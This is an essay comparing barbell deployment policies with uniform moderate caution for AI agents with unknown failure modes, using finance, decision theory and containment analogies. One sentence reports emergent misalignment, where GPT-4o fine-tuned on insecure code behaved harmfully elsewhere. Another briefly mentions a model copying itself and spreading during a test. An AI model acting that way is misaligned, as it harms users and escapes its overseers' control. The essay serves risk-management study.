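# Barbell strategies for deploying AI when its failure modes are unknown

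## What the two deployment policies are and how to compare them

A barbell policy for deploying artificial intelligence places very strict limits on most uses of a system and gives a few uses wide freedom, with a cap on the losses those few can cause and a way to undo their actions. The name refers to the weightlifter's bar and is borrowed from Nassim Taleb, who applied it to investing. The usual alternative is uniform moderate caution, which gives every use the same moderate freedom. The choice between them matters most when nobody can list the ways the system might fail, because the operator cannot write a safeguard for each fault and has to decide how much freedom to give each use.

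No published study appears to test the barbell as an AI deployment policy under that name. The arguments for and against it have to come from portfolio theory, decision theory, the economics of learning, drug trials and software releases. Each field covers part of the problem under its own assumptions, so applying its results to AI is an inference, which is weak wherever those assumptions don't match AI deployment.

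### An agent at 100 sites

Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself, at 100 separate sites, such as branch offices with their own customers, accounts and records. The company sets a permission level between 0 and 1 for how freely the agent may act at each site. At 0, the agent may draft letters and propose payments, but a person has to send them. At 1, it sends letters, moves money and changes records without asking. Uniform moderate caution gives every site 0.05, which might mean that the agent acts alone on one small class of routine tasks. The barbell gives 95 sites 0 and five sites 1, so the average permission is also 0.05.

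A single number for permission leaves out many differences between deployments. An appendix to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists deployment controls that a developer can adjust: how long a chain of actions the system may take, which tools it can use, how closely the provider monitors its outputs, and whether users can retrain it. Two sites at 0.05 could differ on all of these. A permission of 0.05 is also not necessarily one-twentieth as dangerous as a permission of 1. How loss grows with permission is an empirical question, and much of the argument between the two policies depends on the answer.

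The same appendix treats scale separately, as the number of users, running agents and applications. An AI system's scale and what it is permitted to do in each use together make up its exposure, meaning how much of the world its failure could reach. Spitz and Desbiey use the word more narrowly in *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*. In the "risk triangle" of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which they take from earlier work on insurance, exposure means the people, assets or systems that a hazard could hit. By that definition, the cautious policy exposes 100 sites to whatever the agent does on its own and the barbell exposes five, but each of the five could suffer much more harm.

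A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can go wrong. Some failure modes are mundane, such as misreading a date, while others surprise the people who find them. Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o further on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the model then behaved harmfully on prompts unrelated to code, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across test questions. An inspector who checked only the coding work would therefore have missed the wider problem, and one who tried a handful of other questions might have missed it too.

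Engineers have a standard method for identifying possible failures, called failure mode and effects analysis, in which they break a system into its elements and work out how each could fail and what would result. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that methods of this kind are hard to apply to general-purpose AI because engineers developed them for bounded, deterministic systems. Databases of past AI incidents help only somewhat, because most depend on voluntary reports, which may favour events that drew public attention over the most likely or most serious ones.

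### Capping a loss, stopping a system and undoing its effects

The five free sites are tolerable only if the barbell's other two conditions hold. A trial is bounded if its design limits the worst possible loss, regardless of how likely anyone thinks that loss is. If the agent at each free site can spend only from a prepaid account of $20,000 with no overdraft, the five sites together cannot spend more than $100,000, whatever the fault. If the agent can spend freely from the company's main account, the trial is unbounded, even if everyone involved thinks a large loss is very unlikely.

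A bound covers only the channels that its designer thought of. The prepaid account does not limit the harm if the agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, or writes a defect into software that the other 95 sites also run. Harm that spreads beyond the uses enrolled in a trial is a containment failure. In an extreme case that Shevlane and colleagues describe, a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself and spread could end with the model actually spreading.

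A deployment is reversible when its operator can both stop it and undo its effects at acceptable cost. People often conflate the two, and much of what AI developers propose concerns stopping. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to be able to end a deployment at any time and to have systems ready for disabling a model's actions. Ziosi and colleagues discuss halting a release or recalling a model from the market. These measures can't recover a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn. Even where repair is possible, it tends to get harder with time. A technician can restore yesterday's customer records from a backup this morning, but by next month staff will have refused loans and closed accounts because of the wrong entries, and restoring the backup won't reverse those decisions. Stopping a deployment quickly limits how much there is to undo, but the operator still needs a way to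 undo the effects that have already occurred.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How much a company should rely on caps and reversals depends on what it knows about the agent's faults. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. An agent that reads invoices can present a risk in this sense. If it has misread one in 500 over several hundred thousand similar invoices, the company can expect about 20 errors in the next 10,000 and set aside money for them.

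Knight used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual for anyone to form such a group. The first AI agent with authority to negotiate contracts against other firms' agents would be such a case. People can foresee that it might agree to a contract the company cannot honour, but they have no record from which to estimate how often that would happen. Knight considered pooling cases one of the main ways to reduce uncertainty, but he allowed that a sensible person might treat a decision that puts a whole fortune or a life at stake as entirely separate from other decisions.

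Deep uncertainty goes further. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND, defines it as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to use in it, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of the three is enough. Spitz and Desbiey give AI's effect on society as a whole as an example, and some data support it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) collected experts' forecasts about AI and found that roughly half of the total variation came from disagreement between the experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging such forecasts does not produce a frequency in Knight's sense, because there is no group of similar cases behind the average.

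*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau et al., 2019) sorts these conditions into four levels. At level 2, the analyst can attach probabilities to outcomes. At level 3, there are a few plausible futures but no probabilities. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, which has a milder and a severe form. In the milder form, there are many plausible futures, but the analyst can still put some bounds around them. In the severe form, we know only that we do not know. One deployment can involve several levels at once. The company with 100 sites may be at level 2 for misread invoices and at the severe end of level 4 for faults that training has given the agent and no test has yet revealed. The barbell is proposed for these undetected faults. Ordinary error rates and a reserve fund would be enough to deal with misread invoices.

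### What has to be equal, and what counts as better

We can check whether the barbell outperforms moderate caution only if some quantity is equal under both policies. A barbell with one free site is obviously safer than a cautious policy with 100 sites at 0.5, but that comparison is uninformative because the cautious policy allows fifty times as much freedom.

Average permission is the easiest thing to equalise between the policies, because the company sets it directly and doesn't need to estimate harm. But it doesn't measure their outcomes.

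Comparing the policies at equal expected loss would be more relevant, but a company facing unknown faults does not have the numbers to do so. Suppose a site at full permission loses on average 40 times as much as a site at 0.05. Then 100 cautious sites at 0.05 would have the same expected loss as two and a half sites at full permission, and a barbell with five sites at full permission would have twice the expected loss of the 100 cautious sites. If the ratio were ten, the 100 cautious sites would have the same expected loss as ten sites at full permission.

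The company could also set a limit on its total loss. If the limit were $1 million, it could let each of 100 sites lose up to $10,000, or each of five sites lose up to $200,000. This method doesn't require estimating probabilities, but it works only if the cap at each site holds.

Knight gives a reason why the choice is not neutral. Other things equal, he thought it better for an event to cost a hundred people a thousand dollars each than to cost one person a hundred thousand. For anyone who accepts this, holding the total loss equal favors spreading from the outset. The two camps would dispute whether the total does stay equal when a company spreads an untested agent across 100 sites, so it seems better not to assume it. The calculations in later sections therefore hold average permission equal and let the losses differ.

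Comparing the policies also requires choosing a "measure", Lempert and colleagues' term for a standard by which people rank outcomes. They list measures separately from actions and uncertainties, since the same results can rank differently under different measures. Some invented figures for the 100 sites illustrate this by giving the net benefit of each policy, in arbitrary units, if the agent is sound and if it has a hidden flaw.

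| Policy | Agent is sound | Agent has a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform moderate caution | +20 | −30 |
| Barbell | +6 | −20 |

The barbell has the better worst case, −20 compared with −30 for the cautious policy. Regret is the shortfall from the best choice available in the same state of the world. The cautious policy's largest regret is 10, when the flaw exists, and the barbell's is 14, when it does not. Minimax regret, the rule of picking the option with the smallest largest regret, therefore selects the cautious policy. The cautious policy also has the higher expected value if the chance of a flaw is below about 58%, and the barbell does above that. Comparing expected values assumes that later gains can offset a loss, which is false if the loss is ruin, meaning a loss with no recovery.

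The table omits the value of what a firm learns from each policy, because that value comes from later decisions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models a firm's decision about when to adopt AI, proposes three useful questions for a trial: which observation would turn it into a full deployment, which would end it, and what know-how would remain if the firm changed its model or supplier. Without a rule for when to expand or end it, a pilot can become a recurring cost. Five free sites seem to have an advantage for learning, because they show what the agent does with full permission. A hundred sites at 0.05 yield more observations, but of an agent that can do little. If a fault is common and occurs even under tight limits, though, the hundred sites may reveal it sooner.

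There is also no settled convention for making this comparison. Ziosi and colleagues review the rules risk managers use to choose between options, including cost-benefit analysis and robust decision making, which means looking for an option that does reasonably well across many possible futures. They call the suitability of these rules for the most capable AI systems "largely untested", and they think cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit when uncertainty is high and safety is at stake.

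### Policies that resemble the barbell

In a gradual ramp, every site's exposure rises over time. All 100 sites might start at 0.01, move to 0.05 after a quiet month and reach 0.2 by the end of the year. In the second month, the ramp looks the same as uniform moderate caution. A barbell is a pattern across sites at one moment. It can also change over time, for example if the company goes from five free sites to ten after the first five have gone well, but the other 90 stay locked. Shevlane and colleagues describe safe deployment as a gradual process in which a developer widens a model's contact with the world as evidence of its safety builds up. They count early, small-scale deployment as a source of that evidence, and their account is compatible with either pattern.

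A company using a ramp may let absolute risk climb without noticing if it compares each increase in permission only with the last one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers can make this mistake when they judge a new system by how much risk it adds to a shifting baseline, such as their own previous model.

Risk tiers sort uses by known danger and apply stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a version for governments, with conditional controls and regular revision. Tiers can resemble a barbell because some sites end up strict and others loose, but they can loosen the rules at many more sites at once. If 60 of the 100 sites do clerical work that looks harmless, a tiered policy would loosen the rules at all 60. A barbell would loosen them at only five, because the company might be wrong that the work is harmless.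 Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities can pose risks even in settings that seem low-risk. Known danger still helps in choosing the five sites, because harm in a clerical office is usually easier to limit and repair than harm in an intensive care ward.

A total ban with no trials sets all 100 sites to 0. It avoids every loss that the agent could cause by acting alone, but it forgoes the benefits and yields no evidence about how the agent behaves with freedom. Its average permission is zero, so it can't be compared on equal terms, but a barbell becomes a total ban if no site meets the conditions for a free trial. Shevlane and colleagues caution that even a restrictive, scaled-back deployment of a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could pose extreme risk, in which case five free sites would be too many.

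## The barbell portfolio in finance

Bond investors were comparing "barbells" with "bullets" by the mid-1990s, more than a decade before Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) introduced the word "barbell" to general readers. Their comparison resembles the one between five free sites and 100 cautious ones, because both hold an average equal and vary the spread around it. Bond investors can also use decades of prices to check what difference the spread makes.

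### Barbells and bullets in the bond market

A bullet portfolio holds only bonds of medium maturity. A barbell portfolio holds short and long bonds in proportions that give it the same duration as the bullet. Duration is roughly the percentage by which a portfolio's value falls when yields rise by one percentage point.

Suppose one investor puts $100 into a bond that makes a single payment in ten years. Another keeps $50 in cash and puts $50 into a similar bond that pays in 20 years. If interest compounds continuously, each bond's duration equals the number of years until it pays, so both portfolios have a duration of ten years. The table shows their values after all yields suddenly change by the same amount.

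| Change in all yields | Bullet | Barbell |
|---|---|---|
| Up 2 points | $81.87 | $83.52 |
| None | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Down 2 points | $122.14 | $124.59 |

The barbell comes out ahead whether yields rise or fall. When yields rise, the long bond loses value and becomes a smaller part of the portfolio, which makes the portfolio less sensitive to further rises. When yields fall, the long bond becomes a larger part and the portfolio gains faster.

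This curvature is called convexity. Ilmanen's *Convexity Bias and the Yield Curve* (1995) approximates the percentage change in a bond's price as −duration × Δy + ½ × convexity × (Δy)², where Δy is the change in yield in percentage points. For a bond with a single payment, convexity is roughly the square of duration divided by 100. The bullet's convexity is therefore about 1, and the barbell's is about 2, the average of 0 for the cash and 4 for the 20-year bond. When yields move two points in either direction, convexity adds about 2% to the value of the bullet and 4% to that of the barbell. Because the formula squares the change in yield, a move of a tenth of a point leaves the barbell only about half a cent ahead per $100.

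If all bonds had the same yield and yields always moved together, an investor could buy the barbell, sell the bullet and make money without risk. Ilmanen explains that prices adjust to prevent this, and the barbell usually ends up with a lower yield. He compared the two using Treasury bonds on September 1, 1995. The bullet, a ten-year bond, would have returned 6.94% over the next year if the yield curve, the pattern of yields across maturities, had stayed the same. A barbell of equal duration, with 53% in a 30-year bond and 47% in a one-year bond, would have returned 6.23%. Adding the expected value of convexity narrowed the gap from 0.71 to 0.51 percentage points. Convexity alone would have closed the gap only if all yields had shifted by 1.38 points within the year, and the ten-year yield had moved that far only 17% of the time over the previous 15 years.

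Ilmanen also tracked a barbell of 30-year bonds and one-month bills from 1980 to 1994, matching it each month to the duration of a five-year bond. The barbell earned 1.05 percentage points a year less than the five-year bond. Its lower yield reduced its relative return by 0.95 points and changes in the shape of the yield curve by another 0.36, while convexity added back only 0.30. The five-year bond did better in four of the five subperiods, even though the sample included the very volatile early 1980s, when convexity was worth most. But the barbell's returns fluctuated less. The barbell was unusually wide, and Ilmanen warns against applying the result to narrower ones.

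Later studies give little support to the claim that more convexity is always better. Rebonato and Putyatin (2018), in *The Value of Convexity*, used 30 years of US data and removed the effects of changes in the level and slope of the yield curve. They found that neither always buying convexity nor always selling it would have made money, but a strategy that compared the market's price for convexity with a statistical estimate of its value would have done well for extended periods. Pascalau and Poirier, in *Bootstrapping the relative performance of yield curve strategies*, simulated bullets and barbells by resampling blocks of past data, and found that the range of outcomes depended on which model of the yield curve they used. Reitano (1993), in *Non-Parallel Yield Curve Shifts and Convexity*, had already examined why "more is better" fails in practice, focusing on the assumption that yields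 at all maturities move in parallel.

So an investor in a bond barbell pays for protection that helps only when yields move a lot, and this record contains no evidence that the protection is usually a bargain.

### Taleb's barbell

Taleb leaves out the middle for a different reason, which concerns how much the investor needs to know rather than duration. In *The Black Swan* he suggests putting 85–90% of one's money into the safest assets, such as Treasury bills, and the rest into highly speculative bets that cannot lose more than the stake. *Antifragile* (2012) makes the same case with 90% in cash and 10% in very risky securities.

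Suppose someone believes that a medium-risk portfolio has an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 10% a year. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of losing more than 20% in a year is about 2.3%. If the true standard deviation is 20%, the chance is about 16%, and the investor may not discover the mistake until they take the loss. Someone with 90% in Treasury bills and 10% in options cannot lose more than 10% before inflation, however wrong their beliefs about the options are. They still need to estimate the returns to tell whether the options are worth buying.

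That worst case covers only one round of bets. If an investor puts 10% of their remaining money into speculative bets each year and loses all of it every time, they have about 35% of the original money left after ten years, ignoring interest. A company that replaces each failed AI trial with another under a fresh cap can accumulate losses in the same way, so it also needs a limit on the whole series.

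### The maximum-entropy derivation

Taleb later helped give the barbell a mathematical form. In *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014) argue that standard portfolio theory assumes too much knowledge. The theory requires either a full probability distribution for the returns on every asset or reliable estimates of average returns and how they vary together. They argue that professional investors mostly lack this knowledge but work under strict limits on losses.

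Three numbers describe the limits on losses. K is a loss level, such as a return of −10%. The tail probability, ε, is the chance of a return at or below K. The expected shortfall, ν₋, is the average return in those cases. If returns follow a bell curve, these three numbers determine the average return and the standard deviation. With K at −10%, ε at 5% and ν₋ at −15%, the average return has to be about 9.7% and the standard deviation about 12%.

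Geman and colleagues drop the assumption of a bell curve and look for the distribution with maximum entropy, meaning the most unpredictable one that satisfies the limits. For a distribution with density f, entropy is −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, which tends to be larger when outcomes are more widely spread. The loss limits alone give no solution because they don't restrict gains, and spreading gains over a wider range can always raise entropy. The problem needs another constraint, which in the simplest case fixes the average return of the whole portfolio, μ.

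Once μ is fixed, the average return in the cases above K has to be ν₊ = (μ − εν₋) / (1 − ε). The solution is

f(x) = ε f₋(x) + (1 − ε) f₊(x),

where f₋ and f₊ are exponential curves that decline from K in opposite directions. With the same loss limits and μ at 5%, ν₊ is about 6.05%. The chance of losing more than 20% is then about 0.7%, and the chance of gaining more than 30% is about 8%. Bad outcomes cluster near the loss level and good ones stretch out much further. As ν₋ approaches K, everything below the loss level collapses into a spike at K, as it would under a hard cap.

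In this sense, a barbell "emerges" from the mathematics as the portfolio with as much certainty as possible about large losses and as much uncertainty as possible about everything else. The simplest route to a barbell requires no mathematics because, as Geman and colleagues point out, someone with 80% of a portfolio in the riskless asset cannot lose more than 20% of it, whichever model of returns is correct.

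They call the barbell "the optimal solution", but it is optimal only in the sense that it has the highest entropy of any distribution that meets the constraints. One of those constraints fixes the average return at μ, so the derivation gives the barbell's shape but cannot show that it has a higher average return than other portfolios that meet the constraints.

Whether an investor should want this shape is also debatable. Maximising entropy is a sensible way to describe one's ignorance, because it avoids assuming facts one doesn't have, but it makes less sense as a goal. Many people would pick the more predictable of two portfolios with the same average return and the same limits on losses.

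The result also does not rule out medium-risk holdings, because it concerns the return on the whole portfolio, not its contents. An ordinary diversified fund could have a similar return profile if its manager sold everything once losses reached a set level and the sale went through at the intended price. In standard portfolio theory, investors also combine a riskless asset with a risky fund, but the fund should have as little variance as possible for its return, whereas Geman and colleagues want the risky part to be as uncertain as possible.

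### The dispute over tail hedging

Evidence about returns has to come from markets. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which reprints the derivation, describes the barbell as "quite familiar to traders". The best-documented debate about a similar strategy is over tail hedging, which means paying regularly for protection against market crashes.

A typical tail hedge uses put options, which pay out if a share index falls below a set level. The buyer can lose only the price of the option. Mark Spitznagel's firm Universa Investments, which has Taleb as its scientific adviser, sells such hedges. Its recommended portfolio reverses Taleb's proportions, with about 97% in shares and 3% in the hedge, so its results can test the value of a capped bet but not of a large safe holding. Spitznagel told Fortune (2024) that "the entire point … is that they can be longer", meaning that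 the hedge should let clients hold more shares than they otherwise would.

A hedge can lose money on average and still raise a portfolio's long-run growth, as CAIA, a professional association for alternative investments, notes. Suppose shares gain 15% in four years out of five and lose 40% in the fifth. Over the five years, $100 in shares grows to about $105. Now suppose the investor spends 3% of the portfolio each year on puts that expire worthless in the good years and pay four times their cost in the crash. The puts return an average of only 80 cents per dollar spent, but the portfolio grows to about $109 because it has more left to build on after the crash. If the puts were a third more expensive, so that they paid only three times their cost, the portfolio would grow to about $104, less than with no hedge.

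The public dispute began with the crash of March 2020, when the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 12.4% in a month. According to Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy You'd Be Sleeping at Night*, Universa told clients that a hypothetical portfolio with 3.33% in its hedge and the rest in the index had gained 0.4% that month and 11.5% a year since March 2008. Universa also reported a 3,612% return for March on the hedge alone. Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* later explained that this figure is the gain relative to the capital needed for that month's positions. It leaves out what clients had paid for protection in the preceding years.

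AQR Capital Management, a much larger investment firm, replied in *Portfolio Protection?* (2020) that hedging with options can work over short periods but tends to weaken over long ones. Potter, Peterseil and Galouchko report in *An AQR warning and a 3,612 % return* that, in AQR's data, puts easily outperformed in brief crises but fell behind in bad periods that lasted longer than about three years. AQR's follow-up, *Tail Risk Hedging*, compared puts with trend following, which means buying assets that have been rising and selling those that have been falling, and favoured trend following.

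The slow decline of 2022 suited AQR's argument. AQR's *Should Your Portfolio Protection Work Fast or Slow?* (2022) reports that over the first nine months of that year, the protective part of a standard put-buying index gained 3.9% while a trend-following index gained 35.6%. But in the crash of early 2020, many options strategies made exceptional gains while trend following was roughly flat.

Each firm sells the approach it recommends. AQR tested baskets of puts, not the combined portfolio that Universa advocates. Universa's returns are for hypothetical portfolios, and its clients' actual hedges vary. In January 2023, Universa calculated that a portfolio with 2% in its hedge would have grown 11.8% a year over 15 years, against 9.6% for the index. Bloomberg notes that this calculation assumes clients top up the hedge every quarter after losses and move gains back into shares. A person who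 had heard the firm's pitch told Bloomberg that Universa puts the average cost of protection at about 1.7% of the protected portfolio a year.

In an article for Advisor Perspectives, the economist Michael Edesess tried to check Universa's claims independently. He simulated a portfolio that each January spent 3.33% of its value on two-year puts, which would pay out only if the index fell by about 60%, and invested the rest in the index. He compared it with the index alone and with a conventional mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds.

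| Period | Hedged portfolio | 60/40 mix | Shares only |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 – March 2020 | 11.0% a year | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| November 2007 – January 2020 | 8.5% | 7.2% | 8.5% |
| January 2006 – December 2019 | 8.9% | 7.4% | 9.1% |

Edesess concluded that Taleb was right and AQR wrong. He also complained that AQR's follow-up had concentrated on one-month puts only 5% below the market price, an expensive way to insure against a deep crash. His own figures support a more limited conclusion. The hedged portfolio beat the 60/40 mix in all three periods, but its advantage over shares alone disappears if the period ends before the crash of 2020. He chose the hedged portfolio's puts partly because those bought in 2020 would have produced returns like the ones reported for Universa, so the test relies partly on hindsight. He acknowledged that these puts trade thinly and that widespread buying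 would raise their price.

Studies of simpler put strategies mostly support AQR. Harvey, Rattray and Van Hemert found that continually buying puts returned 7.4% a year less than the risk-free rate from 1985 to 2018, according to a summary by Larry Swedroe for Alpha Architect. Klement reports in *Against Cassandras* that the S&P 500's average return since 2004 was 9.2% a year, compared with 6.6% with monthly puts and 7.0% with quarterly ones. In MSCI's *Did hedging tail risk pay off?*, portfolios that combined shares with puts still fell by 43–47% from peak to trough. Capping the loss on each option therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss on the whole portfolio.

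MSCI also found that simple ways of reducing risk across the whole portfolio limited losses as well as or better than tail hedging, without the high cost of the options. Of all this evidence, this comparison comes closest to testing a capped bet against uniform moderate caution, and caution did better.

Universa thinks caution is itself costly. In *The 100% Stock / 60% Bond Portfolio*, a paper from the firm, Lagnado (2024) calculates that US shares returned 10.2% a year from 1926 to early 2024 while a 60/40 mix returned 8.4%, so an investor in shares ended up with 4.9 times as much money as one in the mix. The mix did limit losses in the 2008 financial crisis, when it fell by 30% and shares fell by 55%. But that protection depends on bonds holding up when shares fall, and in 2022 bonds fell too.

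Organisations also find it hard to keep paying for a hedge through quiet years. California's public pension fund dropped its tail-hedging programme weeks before the 2020 crash, as Potter and colleagues recount, although the fund said its replacement measures offset $11 billion of losses. A company with 95 locked sites would face similar pressure to unlock them. Each month without an incident would make the restrictions look more wasteful, without showing whether a rare fault existed.

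### Safe assets, capped stakes and market prices

The Treasury bills in an investor's barbell pay interest, and their value doesn't depend on how the speculative bets turn out. A company deploying an AI agent may have nothing as safe. At a locked site, a hurried employee may still approve a bad payment that the agent has proposed. If every site runs the same model, a hidden flaw at the five free sites is also present at the 95 locked ones. The company can remove the risk by switching the agent off at the locked sites, but then it gets no benefit from the agent there.

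An option contract limits the buyer's loss to the price paid. An agent with full permission can harm customers and strangers, whose claims may exceed what the company set aside for the trial. Without firm limits, the company is closer to an option seller, who collects a modest, regular income in return for accepting a loss with no fixed ceiling. A prepaid account caps the agent's spending, as the price of an option caps the buyer's loss, but it doesn't cap the other harms the agent can cause.

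Financial markets also show investors what a barbell costs. Bond investors in 1995 could see that the barbell cost them 0.71 points of return and decide whether the convexity was worth it, and anyone considering a put can look up its premium. No market prices the choice to give five offices full permission instead of giving 100 offices a little, so a company could give up far more than its barbell is worth without noticing. It could also get the barbell's benefits while giving up little. Bond traders compete away any free advantage a barbell has over a bullet, but no one does this among a company's branch offices, so any advantage there could last.

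## When concentrating exposure is safer than spreading it

Giving five sites full permission is safer than giving 100 sites a permission of 0.05 if most of the harm at a site occurs as soon as the agent has a little freedom there. If doubling a site's permission more than doubles the harm, spreading permission thinly is safer.

### Jensen's inequality

The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved the general rule in 1906. A function is convex if its graph bends upwards, so that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it. For a convex function f, the value at an average is never greater than the average of the values:

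f(E[X]) ≤ E[f(X)],

where E stands for the average. For a concave function, whose graph bends downwards, the inequality points the other way.

Let v(a) be the net value of permission level a at one site, meaning the benefit minus the expected loss. If the average permission is p, the uniform policy is worth v(p) per site. The barbell gives full permission to a share p of the sites and none to the rest, so it beats the uniform policy when

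v(p) < (1 − p)v(0) + p·v(1).

On a graph, v at the average then lies below the straight line joining v(0) and v(1). If a locked site is worth nothing and p is 0.05, the barbell is better whenever a site at 0.05 is worth less than one-twentieth of a site at full permission. The company can make this comparison without knowing the rest of the curve.

Taleb's *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) compares a steady exposure x with an even split between x + Δ and x − Δ. If ½[f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ)] ≥ f(x), the uneven exposure produces at least as much of whatever f measures, which is good if f is a benefit and bad if f is a harm. The bond barbell gained from convexity because the portfolio's value was convex. With an AI agent, the loss may be convex instead, which would be a reason to spread exposure.

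### Accelerating harm and capped losses

Suppose benefits are proportional to permission, so that 100 sites at a permission level of 0.05 earn as much as five sites at full permission, and the two policies differ only in their losses. If a fault costs each site $400,000 × a², where a is its permission level, the 100 sites lose $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. The five sites lose $400,000 each, or $2 million in total, which is 20 times as much.

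Now suppose a fault costs $400,000 × a, where a is the site's permission level, but each site has a prepaid account that caps its loss at $20,000. A site at 0.05 and a site at full permission then both lose $20,000. The 100 sites at 0.05 lose $2 million in total and the five at full permission lose $100,000, which reverses the earlier totals.

The company could remove this advantage by putting only $1,000 in each cautious site's account, which would bring the cautious policy's worst loss down to $100,000 as well. Concentrating exposure would still be safer if part of the loss did not shrink with the account. For example, telling customers about a leaked file costs an office about the same whether its agent could spend $1,000 or $20,000.

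Anything that has survived a long series of small shocks must be harmed disproportionately by large ones. Taleb and Raphael Douady argue in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012) that if a one-millimetre jump did damage in proportion to a thirty-foot jump, a person would already be dead from the accumulated harm. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup, which survives countless small earthquakes but breaks in one large one.

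That reasoning fits a branch office's ordinary clerical errors, because offices have survived thousands of them. It is weaker for a hidden flaw in an AI agent, since no office has a long record of surviving small exposures to it. Some faults, such as revealing a password, may also do most of their damage even when the agent has few permissions.

Even in medicine, the shape of the dose-response curve varies between treatments. *Working With Convex Responses* (2022) notes that dosing methods developed for traditional chemotherapy may not suit newer targeted cancer drugs, whose effect levels off while toxicity is still low. A company would similarly need evidence about its own AI agent before assuming either shape.

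### One hidden threshold at every site

Harm may also arrive all at once. Suppose the agent works properly up to some threshold of permission and wrecks the site if given more. The threshold is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but it is the same at all 100 sites because they run the same model. Benefits are again proportional to permission, and the company keeps what it has earned even if a site later fails.

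At a permission of 0.05, there is a 5% chance that the threshold is lower and the company loses all 100 sites. With the barbell, the company is certain to lose the five sites at full permission, because the threshold is certain to be lower than that. The company could also choose an intermediate arrangement with the same average permission.

| Sites with any permission | Permission at each | Chance of failure | Sites lost in a failure | Expected loss |
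|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 5 | 5 |

The expected loss is the same in every row because each site's chance of failure equals its permission. This relationship is linear, so Jensen's inequality becomes an equality. But the barbell reduces the worst loss from 100 sites to five. It resembles fairly priced insurance, with the loss of five sites as the premium.

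Whether that insurance is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose 100 sites than five. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent applies ordinary risk aversion to deaths and concludes that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one. The same may hold for a company's offices, if the company could rebuild five from a year's profits but would go bankrupt after losing all of them. If the harm rises with the square of the number lost, the expected harm is 5% × 100² = 500 under the cautious policy and 5² = 25 under the barbell.

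These results depend on the threshold being equally likely to lie anywhere. If it were equally likely to lie anywhere below 0.1, but never higher, the cautious policy would lose 100 sites half the time and the barbell would still lose five. If it were sure to be above 0.5, the cautious policy would lose nothing. A company facing unknown faults would have trouble telling which of these cases it was in.

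The assumption about benefits matters too. If a failure wiped out everything a site had earned, the company would keep 95% of its benefits on average under the cautious policy and none under the barbell. The case for the barbell would then depend on its smaller worst loss and on what the company learned from the five failures.

### Containment failure

So far, we have assumed that a failure at the five free sites stays there. Let q be the chance that it spreads to the other 95. The barbell then loses five sites with probability 1 − q and all 100 with probability q, so its expected loss is 5 + 95q. That is 5.95 sites if q is 1% and 9.75 if q is 5%. The cautious policy still loses five on average, so any chance of spread gives the barbell a higher expected loss.

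The barbell can still be safer when judged by the chance of losing everything. That chance is q for the barbell and 5% for the cautious policy, so the barbell is safer by this measure only if q is below 5%. If harm rises with the square of the number of sites lost, the break-even value of q is about 4.8%.

The 5% is the average permission. If the cautious policy gave each site only 0.01, it would have a 1% chance of total loss, and a barbell with one free site would need a q below 1% to beat it. A company that would otherwise be very cautious therefore needs very good containment before it switches to a barbell. It needs even better containment if an agent with full permission could harm outsiders in ways that a tightly limited one could not, because a containment failure could then do more harm than losing the 100 sites.

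Laboratories that study dangerous viruses face a literal version of q. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 1,000 people, including 20 laboratory workers, one of whom had caught a virus resembling the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, the infection grew into an outbreak of at least 50 cases in 42% of the simulations. Testing the workers once a week reduced this to 20–30%, depending on the quality of the tests and the delay before isolation, and testing them five times a week reduced it to 12–19%. Software faults spread differently from viruses, so these rates don't carry over to AI. But the simulations suggest that close monitoring can substantially reduce the rate of containment failure and still leave it well above 5%.

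Estimates of such risks can also differ enormously. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, describes one estimate that each laboratory-year of this work has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same data, adjusted for his own laboratory's extra precautions, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years.

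To settle a disagreement like this, a company has to weight each estimate by how likely it thinks that estimate is, rather than choose the most plausible one. If it is 90% confident that q is 1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that q is 50%, its overall chance of a containment failure is 5.9%. That is above the break-even rate, even though the company's best guess of 1% is far below it.

### Independent thresholds and systems with no flaw

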